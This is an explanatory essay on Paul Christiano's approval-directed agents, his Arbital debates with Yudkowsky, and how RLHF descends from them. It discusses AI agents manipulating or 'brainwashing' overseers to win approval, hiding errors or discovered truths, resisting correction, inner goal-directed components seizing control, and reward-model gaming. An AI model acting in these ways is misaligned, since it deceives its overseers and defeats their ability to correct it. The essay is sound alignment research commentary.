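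Narrow learning could also improve human deliberation. Someone comparing two long arguments may forget half of the first while reading the second. An AI can help with that immediate task by reminding them, without any theory of their ultimate values. Christiano suggested combining such help with plenty of time, a large group of advisers and automated tools. Narrow learning could then even lead back to something close to idealized values, with an outcome defined as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after all this deliberation.

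### Inferring goals to earn approval

Many researchers objected that an AI could learn people's goals more easily than it could learn which actions they approve of. There is plenty of evidence about what people want and what causes what, but judgements of individual AI decisions take a lot of work to collect. A goal such as "win the game", which applies to every position in chess, can also be much shorter to state than a list of all the right actions.

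In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent can infer goals too. He asked readers to imagine having to earn an alien overseer's approval. One simple strategy would be to watch the aliens, work out what they seem to value, and help them get it. Researchers call working out the values inverse reinforcement learning, because it works back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Someone in this position might start with another strategy or eventually find a better one, but Christiano argued that in the long run they should earn at least about as much approval as this strategy would bring.

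The agent would also need few direct judgements, perhaps just enough to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to the outcomes they want. It could learn what those outcomes are by observing people in general.

Christiano favored approval direction even for an agent that infers goals, because an approval-directed agent treats an inferred goal as an approximation that it can depart from. Suppose a household robot has watched a family clean up and inferred that they want clear surfaces. If it pursued this as its final goal, it would throw away the drawings on the kitchen table. An approval-directed robot would predict that the parents would object and would leave the drawings alone. This helps only if the robot can predict the objection.

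In the reply, Christiano described goal inference and approval-seeking as "complements rather than substitutes". He didn't object to AI systems having detailed models of human values, but he objected to making any particular model the final authority. He was not optimistic about finding the right method of inference soon, and he wasn't sure one existed. With approval as the standard, designers could leave part of that search to the AI.

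### What happens when the design is slightly wrong

A small omission from a goal can lead to disaster, as Russell's freezing tenants illustrate. Christiano argued that small errors in an approval-directed design would usually do much less harm. In his 2014 example, Hugh feels extremely apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. The resulting agent would do its work half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error.

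Apathy is a convenient example because an apathetic judge is unlikely to be enthusiastic about anything drastic. If Hugh instead loved bold plans and rarely checked them, the agent would propose bold, unchecked plans that could do serious damage. It would still have no reason of its own to resist correction afterwards. That part of the argument is stronger than the claim that errors lead to listlessness, because it holds whichever mistake Hugh makes, as long as he wouldn't approve of the resistance.

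Christiano applied the same reasoning to a case he borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything the brain contains. An agent that wanted the best possible information about its user might find this plan attractive, but an agent with even a modest understanding of people could predict that the user wouldn't approve. Similarly, if the user approves of the agent shutting down on command, the agent shuts down, even when it believes it could do more good by continuing.

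Christiano later generalized the point to a wider class of systems, which he called act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky. Act-based agents are guided by what the user wants done now, which they may learn through approval, imitation or narrow value learning. Such an agent would treat an instruction like "paint all the cars pink", Christiano's example on Arbital, as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, rather than as its goal. The user would favour steps that get the cars painted, but would also care about side effects, such as paint on the neighbour's car. Christiano wanted agents to learn these other considerations from human judgements, and he acknowledged that not everyone expected this to be easy.

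Arbital's *Act based agents* contains Christiano's most optimistic argument about errors. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that the user wouldn't approve of being killed, wouldn't do it themselves, and isn't working towards it. Christiano imagined all the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape. An agent that starts anywhere near the right interpretation will do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will eventually lead it to that interpretation. The right behaviour thus lies within "a massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough, and designers only have to get the agent to start somewhere inside it.

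This responds directly to the idea that values are fragile. In the telephone number analogy, a caller who knows nine digits and suspects the tenth is wrong can ask for the right one. Christiano made a similar point in his reply about the 2012 definition. He argued that designers should use an imperfect description of people to define a target such as doing whatever people want, and that an AI with that target would often find it best to ask them. He therefore thought the fragility of value had little bearing on whether such approaches could work.

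How much damage an agent does depends on which mistakes it is likely to make. Killing the user is easy to recognize as a mistake, since almost any account of what humans want rules it out. Manipulation is harder to recognize, because good advice and skilful manipulation can both change someone's mind, and an agent with only a vague idea of the difference might manipulate. Christiano also made an exception for serious errors in the underlying framework, which he thought were more likely to cause disasters than a poor model of what humans want. An accurate understanding of approval won't make an agent safe if the agent doesn't actually choose its actions by predicted approval.

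### How idealized values return

Christiano expected a system of approval-directed agents to "converge to the desired limit". In 2014 he wrote that this required only that simple overseers approve of scaling up to more powerful overseers and be able to recognize appropriate improvements. He suggested that Arthur could help by advising Hugh on how to define a better overseer, advising him while he rates actions, or overseeing a more powerful successor.

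A short chain of overseers might look like this:

1. Hugh judges Arthur's actions after an afternoon's thought. He approves when Arthur points out arguments that he has missed.
2. Hugh, now with Arthur's help, takes a week to judge the actions of a more capable agent. That agent proposes a panel of people and AI systems that would check one another's reasoning.
3. Hugh and his helpers examine the proposal, decide that the panel would judge better than they do, and hand over to it.
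4. The panel oversees a still more capable agent and in time approves a better panel.

If every step is a real improvement, what the later overseers approve of comes close to Hugh's idealized values. The 2012 definition was meant to reach the same values, but Hugh's whole process of improvement would have taken place in a thought experiment. In the chain, every overseer actually exists and can refuse to take the next step.

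The process can fail if either of Christiano's two conditions isn't met. If Hugh enjoys being in charge or sees nothing wrong with his own judgement, he won't approve of the panel, and the process stops with his present opinions. That would be disappointing, but people could see the problem and argue with him. It is worse if Hugh wants a better overseer but can't recognize one. He might choose a panel because its members are eloquent or agree with him. The panel would then choose its successor by its own faulty standard, and later overseers might not notice anything wrong.

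Small risks add up over a long chain of handovers. If each handover had a 98% chance of being a real improvement, the chance that twenty in a row would be improvements is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that nobody repairs a bad handover. If the crater argument is right, the true odds would be better, because a slightly worse overseer would still want to find and correct its mistakes. Otherwise, the errors could build on one another and the odds could be worse.

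Even if both conditions hold at every step, two people who start with different values might approve of different improvements and reach different results. Yudkowsky's proposal included a rule for combining everyone's wishes, but Christiano's two conditions address whether an overseer improves and leave open whose approval the chain should start from.

### What Christiano conceded

In 2014, Christiano listed three main concerns about approval-directed agents. The first was whether they would generally be as useful as goal-directed agents, or only with an extremely powerful overseer. The second was whether designers could define approval through examples or would need to share a vocabulary with the machine. He was "cautiously optimistic" about both. The third was whether people could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed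 that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

About a year later, Christiano conceded that approval-direction gives little insight into how a reasoner should recognize that its reasoning may be flawed. The agent behaves cautiously because the overseer wants caution, so the approach "just defers the problem to the human overseer". He also agreed that designers would still have to define who the user is and what counts as reflection, which he considered serious problems for goal-directed agents too.

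He conceded more about value learning. He wrote that it was "not clear" that anything short of the maximally ambitious approach would be enough in the end. Sufficiently clever machines will plan for the long term much better than people do, and people will eventually want to benefit from those plans. That means going far beyond correcting errors that a person can easily recognize. He still expected effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control, though he admitted that nobody understood the relationship very well.

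Christiano was also unsure what made a preference narrow. A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for their research team and live a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the one before, but he couldn't say when learning becomes too difficult or errors become dangerous.

Christiano described limited foresight as a fundamental drawback of all act-based agents. They have only as much foresight as their users, which is also part of why they are robust. For such agents to act wisely, their users have to be wise and roughly the intellectual peers of the machines. He thought this might be realistic, because users could call on other AI systems or delegate decisions to people they trust, as they already do with the engineers at a company like Google. Users could also take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI could make in a few seconds.

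Christiano meant actual humans to stay involved, at most, until all contemporary thinking about AI was obsolete, when society might be ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote. He saw no strong case for planning much further ahead.

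## Why critics say approval leaves the hard problem unsolved

Yudkowsky, the author of CEV, debated approval with Christiano in the comments on several Arbital articles. Their longest exchange, from around the end of 2015, appears under *Task-directed AGI*, an article about AI systems that carry out limited orders from people. They disagreed about whether an AI could safely guess what people would say instead of asking them, and about what would happen when it guessed wrong.

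### A genie that guesses its orders

The article uses two of Bostrom's terms. A genie carries out a series of limited orders, while a sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own. An AI that ran CEV would be a sovereign. According to the article, building a genie instead might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie can ask questions before and during a task, and its makers can limit its power to what the task requires. The makers also need to describe only something like a safe way to cure cancer, which may be easier than describing everything people value.

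Christiano thought act-based agents might count as genies too, since they also rely on people to find short-term strategies that work out well in the long term. Yudkowsky saw a difference, because a genie carries out short-term goals that its programmers have worked out. As he understood Christiano's agents, they would have to repeat the programmers' long-range reasoning internally to predict which strategies people would approve of.

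Christiano replied that this distinction bought little safety at a great cost. To make the comparison clear, he described how to turn any genie into a very similar act-based agent, which he called a pseudo-genie:

1. Start with a genie that behaves safely when a human is involved.
2. Find every point at which it would consult the human or give them a chance to intervene.
3. At each of these points, consult the human with only a small probability. Otherwise, predict what they would have said and act as if they had said it.

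The pseudo-genie saves more work than it might seem to, because people may need help from other AI systems to answer a genie's questions well, and those systems will have questions of their own. If answering each question took ten more genies, each with one question of its own, a single question would lead to 1,110 others within three levels. Christiano also doubted that a genie could avoid predicting people, since it has to know what its user would consider harmful in order to follow an order without doing harm. He concluded that the genie's only advantage was that it made no prediction errors about humans.

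Yudkowsky thought caution would be much easier for an AI to learn than the whole of human value, and he considered this a very large advantage. He gave the example of asking a cautious genie for a burrito. The genie wouldn't need to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. It would need to make the burrito, avoid unnecessary side effects, and report any large effects it expected so that someone could check them. Such a genie would ask some needless questions, and Yudkowsky admitted that a naive version might reorganize the whole universe to minimize its "impact". Christiano was sceptical that this kind of caution was easier to specify.

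### Whether a wrong guess leads to alien goals

Christiano expected prediction errors, but he argued that "the resulting failures don't look malignant". The catastrophe that concerned both of them was an intelligent system working towards goals that no human shares. If a system wrongly predicts that its user wants a report on Wednesday rather than Tuesday, the user gets a late report and complains. Christiano wanted anyone who considered such errors catastrophic to explain how they would lead a system to pursue alien goals. He added the condition that the system must correctly identify human values as the things that humans want.

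He used his own death as a test case. He didn't expect a pseudo-genie to predict instructions that would foreseeably kill him, except in unusual circumstances, such as if he had agreed to die. As in his crater argument, he thought a rough understanding of people was enough to rule such instructions out. He asked whether losing control of one's machines was really so much subtler than being killed. He also suggested training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection. He thought it could catch most of the instructions that people would object to.

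The argument depends heavily on the system caring about what humans want. Training might instead produce a system that cares about a proxy, some signal that usually accompanies what they want. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that there is no good reason to believe any publicly known method of training language models instils preferences about the world itself rather than about such proxies. Another thought this was a weak argument for danger but had difficulty explaining why.

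### Saying yes by mistake

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a pseudo-genie would predict instructions that led to its user's death, and Yudkowsky said he did. He also worried that a more advanced approval-directed agent, searching for a proposal its overseer would accept, might find one the overseer would accept by mistake.

Suppose an agent proposes adding a new chemical to a city's water. The overseer studies the proposal and finds nothing wrong with it, because they don't know that the chemical becomes poisonous in a common type of pipe. The agent predicts that the overseer will approve, so it adds the chemical. People die even though the agent's prediction was correct.

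Christiano's defence treated fatal actions as prediction errors. Yudkowsky replied that writing down a design that did important work and never killed anyone except through a factual error would be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI", his name for AI that is reliably good for people. This would be true even if the program needed an impossibly powerful computer. He didn't think Christiano had presented such a design, and he objected to treating one as a single step in an argument.

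Yudkowsky also predicted several rounds of debate in which he would point out a fatal proposal that the agent would find and Christiano would mention an extra feature that prevented it. If Christiano ever specified a design as completely as AIXI, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that it would kill its operator, and he expected Christiano to disagree for reasons that weren't purely mathematical. This forecast is weak evidence, because it would fit a long disagreement whichever of them was right.

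The argument about mistaken approval is more serious, and it applies more strongly to an approval-directed agent than to a pseudo-genie. In a pseudo-genie, the predicted human comes up with the instruction, so nothing is searching for instructions that the human would wrongly approve. An approval-directed agent compares possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected rating. If one possible action in a million is harmful but would get a top rating by mistake, someone who considers 100 options has about a 0.01% chance of encountering such an action. An agent that compares a billion will encounter about a thousand, and it will take one of them if no good action gets a higher rating.

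Christiano acknowledged that something might go wrong if plans were optimized to get past his classifier, though he thought this should never happen. He also noted that approval-direction, depending on its design, might raise concerns that imitation didn't.

### Searching every possible action

In an extreme version of this objection, Arthur, the agent, has unlimited computing power and a scan of Hugh, the overseer, that is accurate down to the atom. For each possible action, Arthur runs a copy of Hugh, gives it a detailed description of the action, and lets it turn a dial to show its approval. Arthur then takes the action with the highest setting. Because the search covers every possible description, it would find one that brainwashed the copy into turning the dial all the way up, though the action itself might be useless or harmful.

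Christiano accepted a milder form of this in *Abstract approval-direction*. If a system cares about a reward signal and a human sees its proposed actions, the system will tend to choose actions such that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He reported that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

The main reply is that the overseer should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's page of notes on the debate, lists this among Christiano's answers. A smarter overseer will see through many tricks, but even a stupid process will eventually find something that a brilliant overseer misjudges if it searches for long enough. A smarter overseer therefore protects only against a limited search by a weaker system.

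No real agent can search exhaustively, so the number of available actions matters a great deal. An overseer could study every option of a machine that can press one of ten buttons. If an action is a message of 200 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible messages. Christiano argued that approval-directed agents search over single actions rather than sequences, but IssaRice noted that how much this helps depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action.

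Christiano also proposed internal approval-direction, under which Hugh would disapprove of the search for brainwashing messages before it began. One critic IssaRice quotes answered that an approval-maximizing agent still picks the action with the highest score. Unless someone specifies the mathematics it will use instead, it may have the same problems as any other maximizer.

Mistaken approval is thus a problem of overseers who are weak relative to the agent's search. An overseer who was good enough for one agent may be too weak for a later agent with a stronger search.

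### The weak claim and the strong claim

Later in the exchange, Christiano reduced his position to two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weak claim is that it will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also fail catastrophically. The strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, it will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems "obviously and badly wrong" or the original genie would fail.

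Both claims compare the pseudo-genie with the genie, and concern only whether replacing a human with a prediction adds new dangers. They don't address the argument about mistaken approval. If a human accepts a fatal plan by mistake, the original genie will carry it out too, and both claims will still be true. Christiano acknowledged this limit when he described the point as about one step out of ten in his approach. If he was right, there would be a fairly clear research path to removing the human from a safe genie, but this interested him mostly as a key step in his wider research project.

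In a comment on 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, but he pointed out that a person who answers a hundredth question without seeing the other 99 may answer differently from someone who has seen them all. The pseudo-genie's questions might also differ from the genie's in ways that give it new opportunities to steer the human's answers.

His larger doubt was about accuracy. He expected that most genies people would want to build wouldn't predict humans reliably at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail there. He thought an AI might achieve complete accuracy by examining a programmer's brain molecule by molecule, but this might also involve what he called mindcrime, the mistreatment of people simulated in the AI's calculations.

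Christiano himself raised an exception to the strong claim. An AI might believe that it is probably in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human overseer. It would then predict what the superintelligence would say, which could be disastrous if the AI was actually in the real world. A wiser overseer wouldn't solve this problem, because the AI wouldn't be predicting the overseer's answers. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano noted that many parties might want to influence a powerful system's predictions if they could do so with little effort. He set the problem aside in the exchange with Yudkowsky.

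IssaRice's notes describe another danger that a wiser overseer wouldn't remove. An AI may predict people best by using an internal component that reasons about goals, since people reason about goals too. If that component had goals of its own, it might eventually take control of the agent around it. Christiano's reply, as IssaRice understood it, was to use techniques for improving a system's worst-case performance.

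### The tenth barrel

The strong claim relies on dangerous predictions being obviously wrong, and Yudkowsky's main objection was that what is obvious depends on who is judging. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the human shouts, "No, you fool! Red is nothing like white!" The error is obvious to the human, but the prediction was reasonable given what the AI had seen.

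The barrels stand for reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines these as properties that can vary between AI systems, where each system wants to keep its own version. Goals are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, and an AI that wants only paperclips would refuse one that would make it want something else, so neither would change its goals merely by becoming smarter.

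Many faults tend to disappear as a system improves, because an AI that misunderstands general relativity or plays poker badly has reason to correct the problem. Yudkowsky argued that a bad decision theory or a bad prior (the beliefs a system holds before it sees any evidence) can be as stable as a bad goal. He gave this as a reason his institute, MIRI, studied decision theory rather than computer vision.

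Critics say that people's approval depends on the circumstances, so an approval-directed agent may mispredict it in a new kind of case. Suppose an AI has seen Hugh approve of nine treatments that relieve pain. It predicts that he will approve of a tenth, which works by leaving patients unable to care about anything. Hugh would be horrified, but nothing in the first nine cases shows this. Making Hugh wiser doesn't help if the AI never asks him. The objection applies to any agent that acts on predicted approval, though such an agent can avoid the error if it recognizes that the new case is different and consults him.

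Christiano agreed that the wrong settings would not fix themselves. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, he wrote that designers could either find the correct settings and build them in, or build a system that wants to defer to human judgements, including hypothetical ones. He considered deferring much more promising. Deferring to people about decision theory would use techniques that designers already seemed to need for deferring to people about values. He knew of no compelling example in which the agent's temporary settings would plausibly cause a catastrophe before it could adopt better ones. He wrote that blackmail and tiny chances of enormous rewards didn't seem to cause trouble for act-based agents.

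An agent that defers to people must still predict what they would say. Christiano acknowledged to Yudkowsky that such predictions "still have a dependence on prior". In the barrel example, nine red barrels are consistent with any colour in the tenth, so the AI's prediction depends partly on how strongly it initially expected the barrels to be alike.

This also explains why they disagreed about keeping people involved. Christiano thought people needed to be involved only while they could do something the AI couldn't, such as understand other people, so he saw no reason for a strictly superhuman AI to keep consulting actual humans. Yudkowsky answered that people might also have better settings, which a machine can lack even if it is superhumanly good at answering well-specified questions.

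### Small errors over many rounds

Yudkowsky also worried that many small errors could add up to a disaster. He imagined an important remark that a human would make in at least one out of every 100 rounds of commands. In any particular round, the human probably won't make it, so a system that always acts on the most likely prediction will be right about 99% of the time but will never predict the remark. That accuracy is not enough if leaving the remark out of all 100 rounds is catastrophic.

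If the human makes the remark at random, with a 1% chance each round, the chance that they stay silent is about 37% over 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about one in 23,000 over 1,000 rounds. A system could avoid the simplest version of the problem by choosing its predicted answers at random in proportion to their probability, so that it predicted the remark about once in 100 rounds. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice the long silence and give the remark a high probability by the hundredth round. But he thought a system with patchy knowledge of people might make this mistake, and that the decline might be gradual, over a million simulated rounds, with no final round.

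The pseudo-genie's occasional real consultations protect better against slow decline than against fast failure. If it consults the human once in 1,000 rounds, it will receive about 1,000 real answers in a million rounds. About ten of these should contain the remark, which would reveal that something was wrong with its predictions. In the first 100 rounds, however, it has only about a 10% chance of consulting the human at all. The real answers would also be less informative if, as Yudkowsky suggested, people respond differently when they haven't followed the earlier rounds.

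Yudkowsky suspected that the dispute reflected a more general difference. He compared building a safe superhuman AI to building a space shuttle, which a single seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. He thought Christiano didn't share his sense that enough seemingly minor structural problems would add up to "automatic death". Christiano agreed that they differed about the probability of disaster, but attributed this to their views on humanity's competence, the speed of AI progress and the nature of the safety problem. He thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research.

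### What experiments could settle

Yudkowsky denied that the AI systems people ought to build could predict human beings well enough when it mattered most. Christiano denied that poor predictions would turn a system towards alien goals, and he doubted that a genie could be cautious without predicting people. Evidence about how well machines learn human judgements would bear on all three points.

In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano proposed treating nearly every safety problem as a learning problem, as he did with side effects. He called it "an empirical question" which of these problems would be hard for a system to learn. He pointed out that hand-written solutions had a poor record against learned ones in AI, and that setting up a learning problem turns a vague philosophical issue into a precise technical one. Later researchers would also have better learning systems, so he thought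 current researchers should focus on finding the problems that learning couldn't solve.

Yudkowsky agreed that he and Christiano might disagree empirically about how much theory matters in practice, but he worried that their views might not be testable before the critical stage. Christiano could say that better prediction would fix a simple system that behaved badly, and if the system learned a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too similar to the training problems. Yudkowsky also thought they disagreed about policy, specifically about how dangerous it would be to use a system that nobody understood at an abstract level. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

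### What "at length" means

The 2014 rule depends on how Hugh would rate an action if he considered it at length. An objection to that phrase came up in the comments on *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a post about Russell's book on controlling AI. Russell wanted an AI to be uncertain about people's preferences and to learn them from human behaviour. The post's author worried that this required the AI to get a series of components right, including which part of its world model was the human and how that human made mistakes. Approval-direction seemed more robust, because errors in predicting approval "almost certainly don't produce a policy adversarial to human interests".

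A commenter replied that approval-direction had the same difficulty. Designers would have to specify "considered it at length" or get the machine to learn it, and they would also need a model of the current person as a starting point for the reflection. Hugh might reach different conclusions after an afternoon in a library than after an afternoon with a charismatic adviser. Someone has to decide which conditions count, which is much like deciding how to idealize Hugh's values. The commenter still leaned towards Christiano's approach, mainly because it was easier to understand.

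Christiano answered that the agent could learn from examples of what people approved of after reflection, without having to locate the person in its model of the world. Errors would then make the agent less useful rather than disastrous. This is a good answer if people actually carry out the reflection, because "at length" then means the time they spent, such as a week on each decision. But the overseer is then limited to what people can learn in that time, which makes mistaken approval more likely. If the rule instead refers to reflection that nobody carries out, designers still have to define that reflection, as Christiano conceded.

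Reducing one of these difficulties makes the other worse. An overseer who thinks for longer should mistakenly accept fewer bad proposals, but the AI is more likely to mispredict their conclusions because those will be further from its training examples. Christiano's choice of a few hours makes the overseer's judgment easier to predict but somewhat less wise.

Another participant in the discussion observed that approval-direction settles every question about the agent's design by appealing to approval, and called this both its genius and potentially its drawback. The agent can be relied on to keep an accurate picture of the world only if the overseer, Hugh, approves of it having one. If Hugh would be upset to learn that God doesn't exist, an agent that discovered this would have a reason to hide it or to act as if it didn't know. The participant thought that approval-direction relies more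 on what people believe now, while proposals like CEV rely more on what they will come to believe. This difference shrinks the longer Hugh is imagined to reflect.

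## What RLHF kept from approval-direction and what it dropped

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about predicted approval mainly through thought experiments, but a small program already worked this way. It had learned to play Tetris from the reactions of people watching it. Later systems learned from human judgements on a much larger scale, and Christiano helped build the most influential of them. All of these systems kept a human judge, but they used the judge's ratings in different ways.

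### A program that learned Tetris from praise

Knox and Stone (2008) described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the program play Tetris and can respond to each move with a positive or negative signal. The program fits a simple model that predicts the person's response from how a move changes the board. For each new piece, it predicts the person's response to every possible placement and chooses the one with the highest prediction. If the person gives no signal, the program learns nothing from that move, because the person may have stopped watching. After the person leaves, the program keeps choosing the moves it predicts they would reward most.

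Most reinforcement learners try to maximize their total future reward. TAMER tries to maximize only the trainer's response to the current move, because it assumes the trainer has already taken the move's long-term effects into account. In Tetris, a good trainer disapproves of a move that leaves a hole, even though the hole won't cause trouble for another twenty moves. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) called the trainer's signal "a direct label" on recent behaviour. They wrote that it was not an exact replacement for a reward function, and that running a full reinforcement learning algorithm on it would add unnecessary computation.

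The program learned quickly but did not become very good. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines per game, while the best of the four methods it was compared with cleared 5 at the same stage. But one of those methods, a genetic algorithm, cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games of practice. Knox and Stone expected a TAMER agent's performance to be limited by what its teacher could tell it, much as Hugh's ability limits Arthur's.

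TAMER's rule for choosing an action is almost the same as Christiano's, though this doesn't show that he took his from TAMER. The judges are very different, since a Tetris trainer reacts within seconds, while Christiano's agent predicts how Hugh would judge an action if he had hours to think and a staff to help him. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so TAMER's model had to give recent feedback more weight.

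### What Christiano was trying to do

Christiano explained his motives in a 2023 retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that since 2015 he had believed the simplest plausible alignment strategies have people, possibly with help from AI systems, judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. Developers using these strategies then train the model to produce actions that get high ratings. He contrasted this with trying to write down the human utility function.

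This is essentially approval-direction, though the post never uses the term. The post also shows that Christiano considered RLHF a first step. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model that behaved well in training might later turn on people too quickly for them to respond. He was interested in addressing these problems with iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them judge more capable ones, and adversarial training, which involves searching for situations where a model misbehaves and training it on them.

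Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. They had no reason to care about problems that would arise only if the basic strategy worked. Christiano worked on RLHF partly to show that it did work, so that people would start fixing its deeper faults.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered a first experiment with computer-generated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano then hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both schedules were about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving started a team that finished the first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began to apply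 the results in OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, whose best-known result was InstructGPT (2022), a language model trained to follow instructions.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that they followed the basic approach of earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed work by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They listed TAMER as related work on simpler problems. They called the human judge an "overseer", as Christiano had in 2014, but cited none of his posts on approval.

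The documents therefore support a strong link between approval-direction and Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF, but a much weaker link between approval-direction and the algorithm. In one important respect, the algorithm does what he had designed Arthur to avoid.

### How the 2017 method works

The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Three processes run at the same time:

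1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher total of predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.
3. The system adjusts a reward model to fit all the choices so far, and the policy uses the updated model.

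The reward model gives a number *r̂* to each moment, based on what the agent observes and does. To fit these numbers to people's choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed in 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sums of *r̂* over the first and second clips. The formula gives the probability that a person will prefer the first:

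P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*S*₁) / (exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are 2 and 1, it is about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. Training changes *r̂* until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

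With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the true reward, on most of the simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 they spent on computing. This was good evidence that human feedback was not too expensive to use.

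Feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all of it at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model, trained only on early clips, had captured just part of what people wanted, and the agent optimized that part.

What makes the method unlike approval-direction is the first step. The policy maximizes

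*r̂*(*o*₁, *a*₁) + *r̂*(*o*₂, *a*₂) + *r̂*(*o*₃, *a*₃) + …

where *o* is an observation, *a* is an action and, in most versions, later terms count for somewhat less. An action with a low predicted reward can still be worth taking if it leads to high rewards later. Arthur would ignore those later scores. AIXI, the theoretical reinforcement learner that had reason to seize Hugh's keyboard, would count them, and so does the 2017 agent. The human chooses between clips, but the machine is free to find any long course of action that earns a high total.

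### A chatbot's reply as a single action

A language model that answers a question can be much closer to Arthur. Its reward model scores whole replies, because people compared whole replies. If the prompt is *x* and the reply is *y*, the target is

chosen reply = argmaxᵧ *r̂*(*x*, *y*)

apart from any penalty for straying from the original model. The whole reply is one action and receives one score, so there are no later scores to add. With the reward model in the place of Arthur's prediction of Hugh, this is the 2014 rule.

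In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) wrote that the developers of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and several similar systems gave zero weight to the future of a conversation, because they trained each reply on its own score instead of the total score of all the replies that followed. Knox and colleagues called this "an unexplained decision" for anyone who takes the learned score to be a reward. It makes sense if the score is a judgement of the reply that already allows for its effects on the rest of the conversation.

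For example, suppose a user asks for help with a contract and the model replies by asking which country the contract is for. The question doesn't help by itself, but it makes the next reply much better. A rater who looks ahead gives the question a high score, so a model trained on single replies learns to ask. If the rater rewards only what is immediately useful, the model learns to guess the country, because asking earns no credit for the better reply that would follow.

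A model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, so the reply is a single action only if one ignores these steps. Knox and colleagues noted that InstructGPT's training algorithm treats the tokens as a sequence of decisions, with no reward until the last one. The first sentence of a reply therefore gets credit for a high score that depends on the last sentence. Knox and colleagues regarded this as a practical way to search for a good reply, since the user doesn't respond between tokens. But this training allows the model to plan across the whole reply, and a long reply leaves more room for planning than one move in Tetris.

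Chatbot training also drops most of what was supposed to make Hugh's judgement trustworthy. The comparison below is with the basic form of each method:

| | Approval-directed agent | TAMER | 2017 method | Chatbot RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person judges | One action | The latest move or moves | Two clips of one or two seconds | Two replies to the same prompt |
| How long the person thinks | Hours, usually only in the agent's prediction | A few seconds | Three to five seconds | Long enough to read and compare |
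| Who helps the person | Assistants and other AI systems | Nobody | Nobody | Usually nobody |
| What the agent or training maximizes | The predicted rating of this action | The predicted response to this move | The total of predicted rewards over time | The predicted score of this reply |
| Whether anyone judges its thinking | Yes, with internal approval-direction | No | No | No |

OpenAI's researchers did start to fill the third row. Christiano's retrospective mentions early experiments on simple tasks where people needed AI systems to solve parts of the problem. But the version of RLHF that spread didn't include this AI help.

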